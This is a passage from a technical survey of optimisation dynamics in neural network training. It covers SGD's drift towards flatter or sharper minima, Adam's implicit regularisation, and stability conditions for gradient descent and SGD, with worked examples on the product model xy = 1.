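For example, suppose SGD starts on the curve at (2, 0.5) with η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and B = 1. The gradient would reduce a small error xy − 1 by a factor of e in about 24 steps. The imbalance starts at 3.75 and takes about 28,000 steps to halve, by which time the sharpness has fallen from 4.25 to about 2.74. Halving the step size makes the drift per step a quarter as large.

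Arditi and colleagues ran almost the same experiment. They trained the product model on Gaussian inputs with noisy targets, at η = 0.01 and B = 1, from four starting points. Each run quickly reached the hyperbola and then moved slowly along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on which branch it was on.

### A drift that takes η⁻² steps

The same slow drift occurs in much larger models, for a geometric reason. The zero-loss set is like the floor of a valley that is narrow at one end and wide at the other. Noise pushes the iterate off the floor to either side, and the gradient pulls it back. These two effects balance at a typical distance of order √η from the floor.

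At a given distance from the floor, the loss is higher where the valley is narrower, so the gradient on the walls has a small component along the floor, towards the narrow end. SGD moves against the gradient, so this component pushes it towards the wide end. The component has the same sign on both walls, so it does not average out. It is proportional to the squared distance from the floor, which is of order η, so with step size η each step moves SGD a distance of order η² along the floor. SGD therefore needs about η⁻² steps to move a distance that does not shrink with η.

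Blanc, Gupta, Valiant and Valiant discovered this mechanism in 2020. They showed that SGD with label noise moves away from a point on the zero-loss set unless tr H is at a local minimum there. Their local analysis covered about η⁻¹·⁶ steps, during which the trace falls by an amount of order η⁰·⁴ that goes to zero with the step size. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee joined many such phases and proved that SGD with label noise reaches an approximately stationary point of the loss plus the trace penalty.

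Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described the whole path that SGD takes along the zero-loss set. They use a projection to separate fast convergence to the set from slow movement along it. For any parameters θ near the set, let Φ(θ) be the point that gradient flow reaches from θ. Φ is constant along gradient flow by construction, so following Φ(θ) during an SGD run isolates the slow movement. They then rescale time so that one unit of the new time t corresponds to η⁻² steps.

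They prove that, as η goes to zero, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the solution at time T of a stochastic differential equation on the zero-loss set. The equation has a random part, from noise along the set, and a deterministic drift, which includes the effect of noise across it. The theorem holds for any noise covariance, but it requires the minima to form a smooth manifold with positive curvature in every direction that leaves it, and gradient flow must lead back to the manifold from nearby points. Since the result is a limit, it gives no error bound at a particular step size.

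For label noise, the random part vanishes. The noise in example i's gradient points along ∇fᵢ, which is perpendicular to the zero-loss set. The covariance of the gradient noise is (σ²/B)H, and the equation reduces to

dY/dt = −(σ²/4B) ∇ᵀ tr H(Y),

where ∇ᵀ is the part of the gradient that lies along the set. Converted back to single steps, the coefficient is η²σ²/4B, exactly what the penalty (ησ²/4B) tr H gives when gradient flow runs for time η. So for label noise of this kind, the heuristic penalty is right to leading order.

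The averaged penalty does not explain SGD's drift for every kind of noise. Suppose the gradient noise has the same variance in every parameter direction, everywhere on the zero-loss set. The mean squared size of the noisy gradient is then constant along the set, so the averaged penalty does not favour any point on it. Li, Wang and Arora find that SGD still drifts towards smaller values of the sum of the logarithms of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, while also moving at random along the set. On the curve xy = 1 this sum is log(x² + y²), so SGD drifts towards balance but never stops moving randomly along the curve.

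### Does SGD always move towards flatter solutions?

The trace result depends on the noise covariance being proportional to the Hessian. This proportionality holds for a model with a single output and equally noisy targets, but it can fail with several outputs. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model in which SGD can move towards much sharper solutions.

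Xu and colleagues study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by D weight matrices in turn. The targets are a fixed linear function of the input plus noise, whose variance may differ between outputs. They measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. As in the product model, infinitely many weight settings minimise the expected loss, and some are arbitrarily sharp. Xu and colleagues look for the one with the smallest mean squared minibatch gradient, rather than following SGD step by step.

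A network with two layers and two outputs shows why flatness can lose. Let the inputs have two independent components of variance 1, and let the correct function be the identity. Take a diagonal first layer with entries a₁ and a₂, and a second layer with entries 1/a₁ and 1/a₂. With noise variances σ₁² and σ₂², the mean squared gradient for a single example is

2(σ₁²/a₁² + σ₂²/a₂²) + (σ₁² + σ₂²)(a₁² + a₂²),

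and the trace of the Hessian is

2(1/a₁² + 1/a₂²) + 2(a₁² + a₂²).

If the two variances are equal, the expressions are proportional and have the same minimum, a₁ = a₂ = 1. If they differ, a large second-layer weight on the quieter output adds little to the gradient noise, because it multiplies little noise. That large weight allows a small first-layer weight, which reduces the other output's contribution to the noise in the second layer's gradient. The mean squared gradient is smallest when aᵢ⁴ equals σᵢ² divided by the average variance. With noise of standard deviation 10 on one output and 0.1 on the other, this gives a₁ = 1.19 and a₂ = 0.119. The trace there is about 146, compared with 8 at the flattest solution.

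Xu and colleagues prove more generally that all the selected solutions have the same Hessian eigenvalues, whatever the starting point. These are the flattest solutions only if the noise is equal and uncorrelated across outputs. Otherwise, if κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the noise covariance, the trace of the Hessian lies between constant multiples of D√κ and Dκ, so it grows without limit as κ increases.

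They tested this with a three-layer linear network with two inputs and two outputs. It trained on fresh data for 100,000 steps of size 0.01, with minibatches of 10. In one condition the noise on both outputs had standard deviation 10, and in the other the standard deviations were 10 and 0.1. With even noise, the trace settled at the smallest possible value, which their formula puts at 12. With uneven noise, it rose during training, and the formula gives a final value of about 258. The uneven condition had about half as much noise in total, so more noise cannot explain the rise.

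Switching a run with uneven noise to full-batch gradient descent stopped the sharpening. This distinguishes the effect from progressive sharpening, the tendency of sharpness to rise while a network fits its data, which also occurs without minibatch noise.

Xu and colleagues found that uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in small networks with rectified units, trained on targets from a larger network and on MNIST digits, and in recurrent networks and transformers. The gap in sharpness generally widened as the noise became more uneven, but it levelled off when the noise was extremely uneven, which they attribute to the very long training that such solutions require. They suggest that language models may sharpen for the same reason, because some words are far more predictable than others, but they did not test this on a language model.

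Their theory keeps only the leading effect of a small step size, so it may be inaccurate for the linear experiment. At the predicted solution with uneven noise, the largest Hessian eigenvalue comes to about 190, just below the stability threshold of 200 at η = 0.01. A run approaching that solution would therefore be close to instability, where the expansion behind the modified loss is unreliable. Xu and colleagues say that larger step sizes might suppress the sharpening.

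Still, the model is a counterexample to the general claim that SGD moves toward flat minima. Near the zero-loss set, SGD's drift depends on how noise enters the gradients. Label noise with equal variance in every output produces a drift that lowers the trace of the Hessian. Very uneven noise can raise the trace many times over. When there is no noise at an interpolating minimum, SGD does not drift.

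### Learning the identity

Arditi and colleagues used a similar model to examine the weights themselves. In their case study, they trained a linear residual network, in which each layer adds a learned correction to its input. With two layers, the output is (I + W₂)(I + W₁) times the input, and the target is the input plus noise. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task perfectly, as does any pair of weight matrices for which I + W₂ is the inverse of I + W₁.

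With 16 dimensions and equal noise in each, SGD did not generally find the zero solution, W₁ = W₂ = 0. It ended near solutions in which I + W₁ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, and I + W₂ is its inverse. The averaged penalty has the same minimal value at all of these solutions. With weight decay added, runs that started near the identity ended close to the zero solution.

With uneven noise, the singular values of I + W₁ (the factors by which it stretches its input along perpendicular directions) closely followed the fourth roots of the noise variances, as in the two-output example above. In networks of three to five layers, only the first and last layers depended on the noise this way, while each layer in between stretched all directions equally. Weight decay moved the singular values towards 1, but under uneven noise no finite amount of it can bring them all the way to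 1.

The result also depends on how the function is parameterized. Arditi and colleagues replaced each weight matrix W with a product AB of two matrices of the same size. The network can still represent exactly the same functions, but the corrections shrank almost to zero without weight decay. This happens because the gradient for B is multiplied by A, and the gradient for A is multiplied by B. When both matrices are zero, every example's gradient is zero even though the targets are noisy, and no other solution has this property. The table gives the combined size of the two corrections relative to the input, after 800,000 steps with equal noise, averaged over six runs.

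| Type of layer | Single matrix W | Product AB |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.915 | 0.0016 |
| With rectified units | 0.868 | 0.0028 |

Both versions of the linear networks started from the same function, so the difference comes from the parametrisation. The theory covers only linear networks, but the runs with rectified units suggest that it extends further.

In one set of experiments, Arditi and colleagues gave both the inputs and the noise uneven covariances, with principal axes 45 degrees apart. The learned weights then differed clearly from those predicted by the averaged penalty. The gap grew as the covariances became more uneven. It remained when they reduced the step size from 0.02 to 0.005 and lengthened the runs in proportion to η⁻², although an error caused by finite steps should have shrunk.

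They do not explain the mismatch, but one possible cause is the drift in the limiting equation. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, describe this drift as a semi-gradient. It is the derivative of a weighted sum of curvatures, taken as if the weights were fixed, although they depend on the noise and change along the zero-loss set. The drift therefore need not be the gradient of any function, so minimising an averaged penalty may not predict where SGD ends up.

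### Adam near the zero-loss set

Li, Wen and Lyu extended the limiting equation to Adam. Under label noise, they find that SGD lowers the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ, while Adam lowers the sum of their square roots,

Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ.

By a rough calculation, the square root comes from how Adam scales the gradient. Near zero loss, the gradients are almost pure noise, and the variance of component i is proportional to Hᵢᵢ. Adam divides each component by the square root of its average squared gradient, which here is proportional to √Hᵢᵢ, so a contribution of Hᵢᵢ becomes Hᵢᵢ/√Hᵢᵢ = √Hᵢᵢ.

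In the product model, the diagonal entries of the Hessian are y² and x², so Adam lowers |x| + |y|. On the curve xy = 1, this sum is also smallest at the balanced points.

Li, Wen and Lyu illustrate the difference with a noisy loss whose minima form an ellipse, tilted at 45 degrees to the parameter axes:

(x + y)²/(2a²) + (y − x)²/(2b²) = 1.

In their runs, SGD drifted to a tip of the ellipse, where the trace is smallest, and Adam stopped nearer to one of the axes. The formulas agree with this. For a = 2 and b = 1, the trace is smallest at (1.41, 1.41) and its mirror image, while Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ is smallest at points such as (0.95, 1.58). At that point, changing x does not change the output to first order. For a given trace, Σᵢ √Hᵢᵢ is smaller when the curvature is concentrated in fewer parameters.

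This result concerns a different stage of training from the earlier, seemingly conflicting finding that full-batch Adam, with its usual settings, tends to work against small gradients. The full-batch correction acts while the loss is still falling. The slow drift needs gradient noise and acts near zero loss, over about η⁻² steps. Li, Wen and Lyu regard the results as complementary. They also find that averaging past gradients, which β controls, has no effect on the slow drift to leading order.

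Unlike the limit for SGD, their theorem has an error bound, of order η⁰·²⁵ up to logarithmic factors. It assumes that 1 − ρ, where ρ is the decay rate of the average of squared gradients, shrinks in proportion to η², so that this average changes as slowly as the position on the zero-loss set. Typical settings are far from this. With ρ = 0.999 and η = 0.001, the average changes over about 1,000 steps, while the drift takes on the order of a million. Li, Wen and Lyu chose their assumption because an average that changes much faster is hard to analyse.

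## At which zero-loss solutions can gradient descent and SGD settle?

Every zero-loss point is a fixed point of gradient descent and of SGD without label noise, meaning that their updates leave it unchanged. But small disturbances die out around some of these points and grow around others. In 2018, Wu, Ma and E proposed that, because of this difference, a run can converge only to zero-loss points that do not repel nearby iterates.

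Stability restricts where a run can end, whereas the modified losses describe its path. Wu and Su (2023) point out in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that these restrictions do not depend on the starting point.

### Gradient descent and minima sharper than 2/η

Near a minimum whose sharpness exceeds the stability threshold 2/η, gradient descent enlarges the error along the steepest direction at every step. In the product model, one step changes the error e = xy − 1 to

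e[1 − η(x² + y²) + η²e(1 + e)].

Close to the curve xy = 1, the last term is negligible, so the error grows whenever x² + y² exceeds 2/η. The iterates can then converge only if the bracket is exactly zero at some step, which puts them on the curve.

Gradient descent can jump exactly onto an unstable minimum. When the step size η is 1.21, for example, every minimum is unstable. From (1/1.1, 0), one step leaves x unchanged and moves y to 1.21/1.1 = 1.1, so the product xy is exactly 1 and gradient descent stops. The sharpness there is 2.04, above the threshold of 1.65. But the starting points that allow such a jump form curves in the plane, which have no area, and a rounding error is enough to miss them.

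Bolte, Le and Pauwels (2025) prove the general version in *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalue filtering at equilibrium*. Suppose the loss is twice continuously differentiable and definable. Then, for almost every step size η and starting point, if gradient descent converges, all the Hessian eigenvalues at the limit lie between 0 and 2/η. The usual training losses are definable, as are polynomials, exponentials, logarithms and any composition of them. Differentiability is the more restrictive condition, since networks with rectified units do not satisfy it.

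The proof first shows that, near a repelling fixed point, the points whose iterates stay close forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the parameter space. A run that converges to the fixed point must land on this surface at some step, so the proof must also show that only a negligible set of starting points can land there. This could fail if one step flattened a whole region. For example, if a one-parameter loss is quadratic with curvature exactly 1/η over some interval, a single step sends the entire interval to one point, which could be an unstable minimum of the full loss. Bolte and colleagues show that for a definable loss such flattening can occur at only finitely many step sizes.

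Earlier work by Ahn, Zhang and Sra assumed that a gradient descent step cannot map a set of positive measure to a set of measure zero. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) proves this for linear networks with the squared loss. The determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in the weights that is not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. The paper also proves that above some critical step size, all minima are unstable and almost no starting point leads to any of them.

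For xy = 1 the critical step size is 1. At smaller step sizes the theorem of Bolte and colleagues leaves a window of possible limits around the balanced points. In terms of the imbalance, the condition x² + y² ≤ 2/η becomes

|x² − y²| ≤ (2/η)√(1 − η²).

At η = 0.4, the imbalance can be at most 4.58 in absolute value, so on the positive branch x lies between 0.46 and 2.19. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar plot runs at this step size that converge within this range, and a run at η = 1.1 that does not converge.

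Both theorems rule out certain limits, but neither proves that gradient descent converges. Bolte and colleagues note that nobody has proved the reverse inequality for neural networks. That inequality would explain why the sharpness so often ends up near 2/η and not far below it.

### SGD in one dimension

For SGD, the curvature changes from step to step. Suppose there is one parameter, with u the distance from an interpolating minimum, and let the minibatch loss at each step be hu²/2, where SGD draws the curvature h at random and independently of earlier steps. Then one step multiplies u by 1 − ηh. Squaring and averaging gives

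E[uₖ₊₁²] = (1 − 2ηE[h] + η²E[h²]) E[uₖ²].

The mean-square error stays bounded exactly when the bracket is at most 1, that is, when

η ≤ 2E[h]/E[h²].

Since E[h²] is the squared mean of h plus its variance, the step-size threshold for SGD is never larger than 2/E[h], the threshold for gradient descent on the average loss. A step on an unusually flat minibatch does not offset the overshoot on an unusually sharp one.

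In the product model, suppose the examples have inputs r with mean square 1, and targets equal to the inputs. The average loss is (1 − xy)²/2 as before. An example with input r has curvature r²(x² + y²) across the curve and none along it, so the one-dimensional condition applies with this h. For single-example steps it becomes

x² + y² ≤ (2/η)/E[r⁴].

If all inputs have size 1, SGD has the same sharpness limit as gradient descent. With the inputs 0 and √2, E[r⁴] is 2, so this limit is halved. With Gaussian inputs, E[r⁴] is 3, so at η = 0.1 SGD can settle only where the sharpness is below 6.67, compared with 20 for gradient descent.

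### Many parameters

With many parameters, Wu and Su replace the mean-square error by the second-moment matrix E[δδᵀ], where δ is the deviation from the minimum. They linearise SGD around the minimum, use single-example steps and the squared loss, and call a zero-loss solution linearly stable if the norm of this matrix never exceeds its initial value. Stability in this sense requires

tr H ≤ 2/η.

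A short calculation shows why. A step on example i multiplies δ by I − ηgᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of the model's output on that example. If the initial deviation has variance 1 in each of d directions, the mean of ‖δ‖² after one step is

d − 2η tr H + η² · mean of ‖gᵢ‖⁴.

The mean of ‖gᵢ‖² is tr H, so the mean of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ is at least (tr H)². If tr H exceeds 2/η, the last term outweighs the middle one, so the disturbance has already grown.

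For gradient descent, only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian has to stay below 2/η, but for SGD with single examples, the sum of all the eigenvalues has to, and it can be much larger. Suppose 100 examples have mutually perpendicular output gradients, each with squared length 100. The Hessian of the average loss then has 100 eigenvalues equal to 1, so gradient descent is stable up to η = 2. But the loss on a single example has curvature 100 along that example's gradient, so SGD is stable only up to η = 0.02. This equals 2/tr H, so in this case the necessary condition is also sufficient.

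Growth in the first step violates Wu and Su's definition, but the error could still shrink later. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, found the exact step size up to which the mean-square error remains bounded in the long run, for any batch size. Write M for the second-moment matrix and Hᵢ for the Hessian of the loss on example i. If SGD draws a fresh minibatch of B out of N examples at each step, M changes to

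M − 2η C(M) + η² D(M),

where

C(M) = (HM + MH)/2,

D(M) = (1 − p)HMH + p · (1/N) Σᵢ HᵢMHᵢ,

p = (N − B)/(B(N − 1)).

Both C and D are linear in M, so one can write them as matrices acting on the list of M's entries. The threshold is

η = 2/λₘₐₓ(C⁺D),

where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of C and λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue. With one parameter, C multiplies by the mean curvature and D by the mean squared curvature of a minibatch, which brings back the earlier formula.

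The batch size B affects the stability threshold only through p, which falls from 1 for single examples to 0 for the full batch. Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that the threshold never falls as the batch grows, so a smaller batch can shrink the set of stable minima but not enlarge it. They also prove that SGD has the same threshold as a simpler process, which at each step uses one random example with probability p and the whole data set otherwise. When the number of examples N is large, p is about 1/B, so they conclude that SGD with even a moderate batch size has nearly the same threshold as gradient descent.

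That conclusion holds only if the examples have similar Hessians. In the example with 100 perpendicular gradients, a minibatch of size B has curvature 100/B in each direction it covers, so the step-size threshold is 0.02B. With ten examples per step, the threshold is 0.2, only a tenth of its value for gradient descent. Accordingly, Mulayoff and Michaeli's bound on the required batch size grows with the variance of the per-example Hessians.

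C and D have as many rows as the square of the number of parameters, so nobody can compute the exact threshold for a large network. Mulayoff and Michaeli therefore give two upper bounds on it. One applies the one-dimensional formula along the Hessian's top eigenvector, using the variance of the per-example curvatures in that direction. The other is

2 tr H / [(1 − p)‖H‖² + p · mean of ‖Hᵢ‖²],

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For single-example steps and the squared loss it is at most 2/tr H, so Wu and Su's condition also holds for long-run boundedness.

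In experiments on MNIST digits, the theory correctly predicted the largest stable step size and how it depends on the batch size. SGD also appeared to converge at the edge of its mean-square stable region in at least some of the training regimes tested.

### Typical runs

A mean can grow because a few runs blow up while nearly all the others converge. In one dimension, the error after k steps is u₀ times the product of the factors 1 − ηhⱼ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and by the law of large numbers the average of its terms approaches

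E[log|1 − ηh|].

If this number, the Lyapunov exponent, is negative, almost every run of the linearised dynamics converges to the minimum, and if it is positive, almost every run moves away. The logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithm, so the exponent is negative whenever the mean-square error decays, but it can also be negative when the mean-square error does not decay.

With more parameters, the factors are matrices that may not commute, and the exponent is the long-run growth rate of their product. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, define it using only the directions perpendicular to the zero-loss set, because the linearised steps leave the component along the set unchanged. They prove that if the exponent is negative at a solution, SGD has a positive probability of converging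 to a zero-loss point within any given neighbourhood of that solution. If the exponent is positive, SGD has zero probability of converging to points near the solution.

Their theorem covers the actual nonlinear algorithm, for regression with a single output and one example per step. It assumes that the output gradients of the examples are linearly independent at every zero-loss solution. The starting distribution must give positive probability to every region of positive volume, as a Gaussian does. Like the theorems for gradient descent, it excludes updates that map such a region to a set of zero volume, and it places another mild condition on the minimum. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives the same criterion for convergence in probability.

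The Lyapunov criterion can allow large step sizes even when it rules out smaller ones. Suppose SGD samples two losses, with curvatures 1 and 10, with equal probability. Mean-square stability requires η below 0.218. The Lyapunov exponent is negative for η below 0.230, positive above that, and negative again between 0.870 and 1.1. Near η = 1, a step on the flatter loss almost eliminates the error, which more than offsets a step on the sharper loss that multiplies it by about 9. Mulayoff and Michaeli mention that the step sizes that are stable in probability can form separate intervals like these, whereas those that are stable in mean square always form a single interval.

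At such a step size, the parameters swing widely before they settle, and in a neural network these swings could easily take them outside the region where the linearisation is accurate.

### An example in which one minibatch decides

Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, show that linearisation can also mislead in the other direction, by declaring a step size stable in mean square when the true mean diverges. Their example has one parameter and two losses,

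f₁(x) = x²/2 + x⁴/4 and f₂(x) = ax²/2, with a between 0 and 1.

SGD picks one of them at random at each step. Both have their minimum at 0, so this is an interpolating minimum. Take a = 0.5. The curvatures there are 1 and 0.5, and the linearised mean-square condition gives

η ≤ 2(1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4.

Mulayoff and Stich prove that the expected distance from the minimum grows without limit for every step size η above 2 and every non-zero starting point.

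The proof uses a single, extremely unlikely sequence of draws, in which SGD picks f₁ every time. A step on f₁ changes |x| to (η − 1)|x| + η|x|³, which is always an increase when η is above 2. Once |x| is large, the cubic term dominates, and the number of digits in |x| roughly triples with each step. The probability of the sequence only halves with each step, so |x| grows much faster than the probability shrinks.

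Iterating the rule at η = 2.2 from x = 0.01 shows how abrupt this is:

| Number of steps, all on f₁ | Distance from the minimum | Probability | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 281 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00007 |
| 23 | 4.9 × 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 |
| 24 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

A typical run from the same point behaves quite differently. Near the minimum, a step on f₁ multiplies the distance by 1.2 and a step on f₂ multiplies it by 0.1. Over many steps the distance shrinks on average by a factor of √0.12, or about 0.35, per step. To escape from 0.01, a run needs around 20 draws of f₁ almost without interruption, and the chance of this is below one in a million. The Lyapunov exponent stays negative all the way to η = 3. The same two curvatures therefore give four different limits on the step size:

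| Criterion | Largest step size |
|---|---|
| Stable on each of the two losses separately | 2 |
| Linearised SGD, bounded mean-square error | 2.4 |
| Gradient descent on the average loss | 2.67 |
| Typical SGD run started close to the minimum | 3 |

SGD can therefore diverge in expectation and still be likely to reach the minimum, so averages over runs can't be used to describe what most runs do. No non-zero starting point guarantees convergence, however, because a long enough streak of f₁ will carry the iterate away from the minimum.

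The result also depends on the loss far from the minimum. Mulayoff and Stich's general theorem requires that gradient descent on at least one minibatch alone diverge faster than exponentially. Gradient descent cannot diverge that fast if the gradients of the minibatch losses grow at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum, so the theorem does not apply in that case. It also does not apply if gradient descent on the unstable minibatch settles into a bounded oscillation, as it can for some shapes of the loss.

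The independent draws also matter. If SGD instead uses each of the two losses once per epoch, f₁ never comes up more than twice in a row, and each epoch multiplies a small distance from the minimum by about (η − 1)(η/2 − 1). This factor is below 1 for η between 2 and 3, so every run that starts close enough to the minimum converges, as does the mean.

Mulayoff and Stich also give a sufficient condition. If

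η < 2/(sharpness of the minibatch loss)

for every possible minibatch, then all even moments of the distance go to zero for runs that start close enough to the minimum. In the example this means η < 2, so there the condition is nearly necessary as well. They assume that the losses are analytic near the minimum and that each example's loss curves upwards in every direction. A curve of zero-loss solutions such as xy = 1 violates the second assumption, because the loss is flat along it.

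It is therefore unclear which criterion best describes real training. The theory of typical runs allows SGD to settle at minima that are too sharp for gradient descent, as the last row of the table illustrates, but Mulayoff and Stich remark that experiments have not shown this. Mulayoff and Michaeli's runs, which ended at the edge of the mean-square region, also suggest that the stricter limit is more relevant, but the experiments were small and used one data set.

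### What stability leaves undecided

All of these criteria exclude some solutions but don't determine which of the remaining ones is reached. For example, suppose we minimize (1 − xy)²/2 starting from (3, 0). Gradient flow conserves the imbalance x² − y² = 9 and reaches a minimum with sharpness 9.2. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 cannot settle there because the sharpness exceeds its stability limit of 2/η = 5. When we iterate the updates, the run crosses to the negative branch and stops at a sharpness of about 2.02. The stability condition correctly predicts a final sharpness below 5, but it doesn't explain why the value is 2.02 rather than 3 or 4.9.

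At small step sizes, the stability condition often rules out no minimum that gradient descent would otherwise reach. With η = 0.01, every minimum with sharpness up to 200 is stable, and the earlier run from (2, 0.25) would end at a sharpness near 4.4 with or without that limit.

A looser bound on sharpness does not imply a sharper solution. For gradient descent with momentum β, Bolte and colleagues prove that the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the point it converges to is at most 2(1 + β)/η. At β = 0.9, this allows nearly twice the sharpness allowed without momentum. But when they trained a small network on MNIST with minibatches of 128 and η = 0.01, the largest eigenvalues at the end of training were smaller with momentum than without it. They suggest that momentum averages out some of the minibatch noise, which their theory ignores. Momentum also strengthens the penalty on the squared gradient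 norm in the modified loss, which would also favor smaller eigenvalues.

Iterates repelled by an unstable minimum may diverge, move to a flatter part of the zero-loss set, or keep jumping from one side of the minimum to the other. The second derivatives at the minimum are not enough to predict which will happen.

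## How does the shape of the loss near zero decide whether the iterates settle?

Iterates that an unstable minimum repels can still stay close to it. Whether they do depends on how fast the slope of the loss grows with distance from the minimum. For any loss l of the output xy, one step of gradient descent changes the output to

(x − ηl′y)(y − ηl′x) = xy − η(x² + y²)l′ + η²(l′)²xy.

Near the zero-loss set the last term is small. Write r = xy − 1 for the output error and s = x² + y². With s held fixed, the error follows gradient descent on l itself, with step size ηs:

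r → r − ηs·l′.

In the full model s does change, because a lasting oscillation keeps reducing the imbalance, but it changes slowly when η is small.

### Powers of the error

Take the loss |r|^p/p with p > 1. Its slope has size |r|^(p−1) and the sign of r, so the update is

r → (1 − ηs|r|^(p−2)) r.

For p = 2 the bracket is 1 − ηs at every distance, which gives the familiar threshold ηs = 2.

For p between 1 and 2 the curvature is infinite at r = 0, and |r|^(p−2) grows without limit as the error shrinks. A small enough error therefore changes sign and grows at any step size, while a large one shrinks. In between, the bracket equals −1 and the error only changes sign. This happens at

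|r| = R = (ηs/2)^(1/(2−p)).

The iterates then alternate between R and −R. This period-two oscillation is stable because the derivative of the update with respect to r at ±R is 1 − 2(p − 1) = 3 − 2p, which lies between −1 and 1, so small deviations die out.

Runs that start far away also end up in this oscillation. In units of R, a step moves a positive error u to u − 2u^(p−1). The new error's distance from −1 is |(u − 1) − 2(u^(p−1) − 1)|, which is smaller than the old error's distance from 1, |u − 1|, because u^(p−1) lies between 1 and u. Each step therefore brings the error closer to one end of the oscillation, unless it lands exactly on zero.

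For example, with p = 1.5 and η = 0.1 near the minimum (2, 0.5), s is 4.25 and the error settles at about ±0.045. The term left out of the update is about 1% of the size of that error.

For p above 2 the curvature at r = 0 is zero, so the minimum attracts nearby iterates at every step size. The same formula for R now gives the distance from the minimum within which iterates converge. An oscillation between R and −R still exists, but 3 − 2p is below −1, so it is unstable, and errors larger than R grow. Convergence from inside R is slow. For p = 4 the error after k steps is about 1/√(2ηsk), so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps.

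| Exponent p | ηs = 0.5 | ηs = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | oscillates at ±0.0625 | oscillates at ±1.56 |
| 2 | converges | diverges |
| 4 | converges if the error starts below 2 | converges if the error starts below 0.89 |

### Two minima with the same curvature

Many losses have a finite, positive curvature at their minima, as in the case p = 2. Just above the stability threshold, higher derivatives then decide the outcome. Mulayoff and Stich compare two functions of one parameter,

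x²/2 + x⁴/4 and x²/2 − x⁴/4,

which both have curvature 1 at x = 0 and therefore the same threshold, η = 2. The function with the plus sign is f₁ from the earlier SGD example. Above the threshold every step on it increases |x|, so every run that does not start at zero diverges. Even below the threshold, a run diverges if it starts farther out than √(2/η − 1), which is 0.23 at η = 1.9.

With the minus sign the update is

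x → −(η − 1)x + ηx³.

The cubic term now works against the growth. The iterate goes from x to −x when η − 1 − ηx² = 1, so the amplitude of the oscillation is

√(1 − 2/η).

At η = 2.1 this is 0.218. The derivative of the update there is 2η − 5, so the oscillation is stable for η between 2 and 3. As η increased further, Mulayoff and Stich's runs showed longer cycles, then chaos, and diverged once η exceeded 4. If the step size drops below 2 during the oscillation, the iterates converge to the minimum.

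Every period-two oscillation satisfies a simple identity. If gradient descent on a function f alternates between u₁ and u₂, then u₁ − u₂ = ηf′(u₁) and u₂ − u₁ = ηf′(u₂). Subtracting and rearranging gives

(f′(u₁) − f′(u₂))/(u₁ − u₂) = 2/η.

The left side is the average of f″ between the two points. The curvature at the minimum is above 2/η, so a small oscillation can exist only if the average curvature falls as the oscillation widens. The average falls for x²/2 − x⁴/4 and rises for x²/2 + x⁴/4.

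### The product-stability condition

Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, turned this into a condition on derivatives at the minimum. Let u be the distance from the minimum, with its sign, and write a, b and c for the second, third and fourth derivatives there. The slope is then

f′(u) = au + bu²/2 + cu³/6 + …

Exactly at the threshold, ηa = 2, and one step sends u to

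−u − (b/a)u² − (c/3a)u³ + …

Applying the same rule again cancels the u² terms, which leaves

u − (2/3a²)(3b² − ac)u³ + …

The bracket is the quantity that Gan later named product-stability:

3(f‴)² − f″f⁗.

Now raise the step size slightly, so that ηa = 2 + δ. Two steps multiply a very small u by (1 + δ)², or about 1 + 2δ, which pushes it away from the minimum. If the product-stability is positive, the cubic term pulls it back, and the two effects balance at

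u² ≈ 3a²δ/(3b² − ac).

For the loss x²/2 − x⁴/4, the product-stability is 6 and the formula gives u² ≈ δ/2. This agrees to leading order with the exact value, u² = 1 − 2/η.

Chen and Bruna proved that the oscillation exists when the product-stability is positive and f‴ is not zero. When f‴ is zero, their condition is instead on the first non-zero derivative beyond the second, which has to be negative if its order is even. Gan proved that nearby iterates converge to the oscillation.

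A negative fourth derivative helps because the curvature then falls on both sides of the minimum. A third derivative of either sign also helps, because it makes one side flatter and shifts the centre of the oscillation towards that side by about |b|u²/(2a). This shift lowers the average curvature by b²u²/(2a), while the fourth derivative changes it by cu²/6. The total change is −(3b² − ac)u²/(6a), which has the opposite sign to the product-stability.

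Adding x³/3 to the function on which gradient descent diverged gives x²/2 + x³/3 + x⁴/4. This function is still convex and still grows faster than a quadratic far from the minimum, but its product-stability is 3 × 4 − 6 = 6. Gradient descent at η = 2.05 from x = 0.14 settles into a stable oscillation between 0.146 and −0.203, but at η = 2.1 a run from 0.2 drifts outwards for about forty steps and then diverges. Product-stability guarantees an oscillation only for step sizes in some range above the threshold, and the first four derivatives at the minimum do not determine how wide that range is.

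### Losses that flatten away from the minimum

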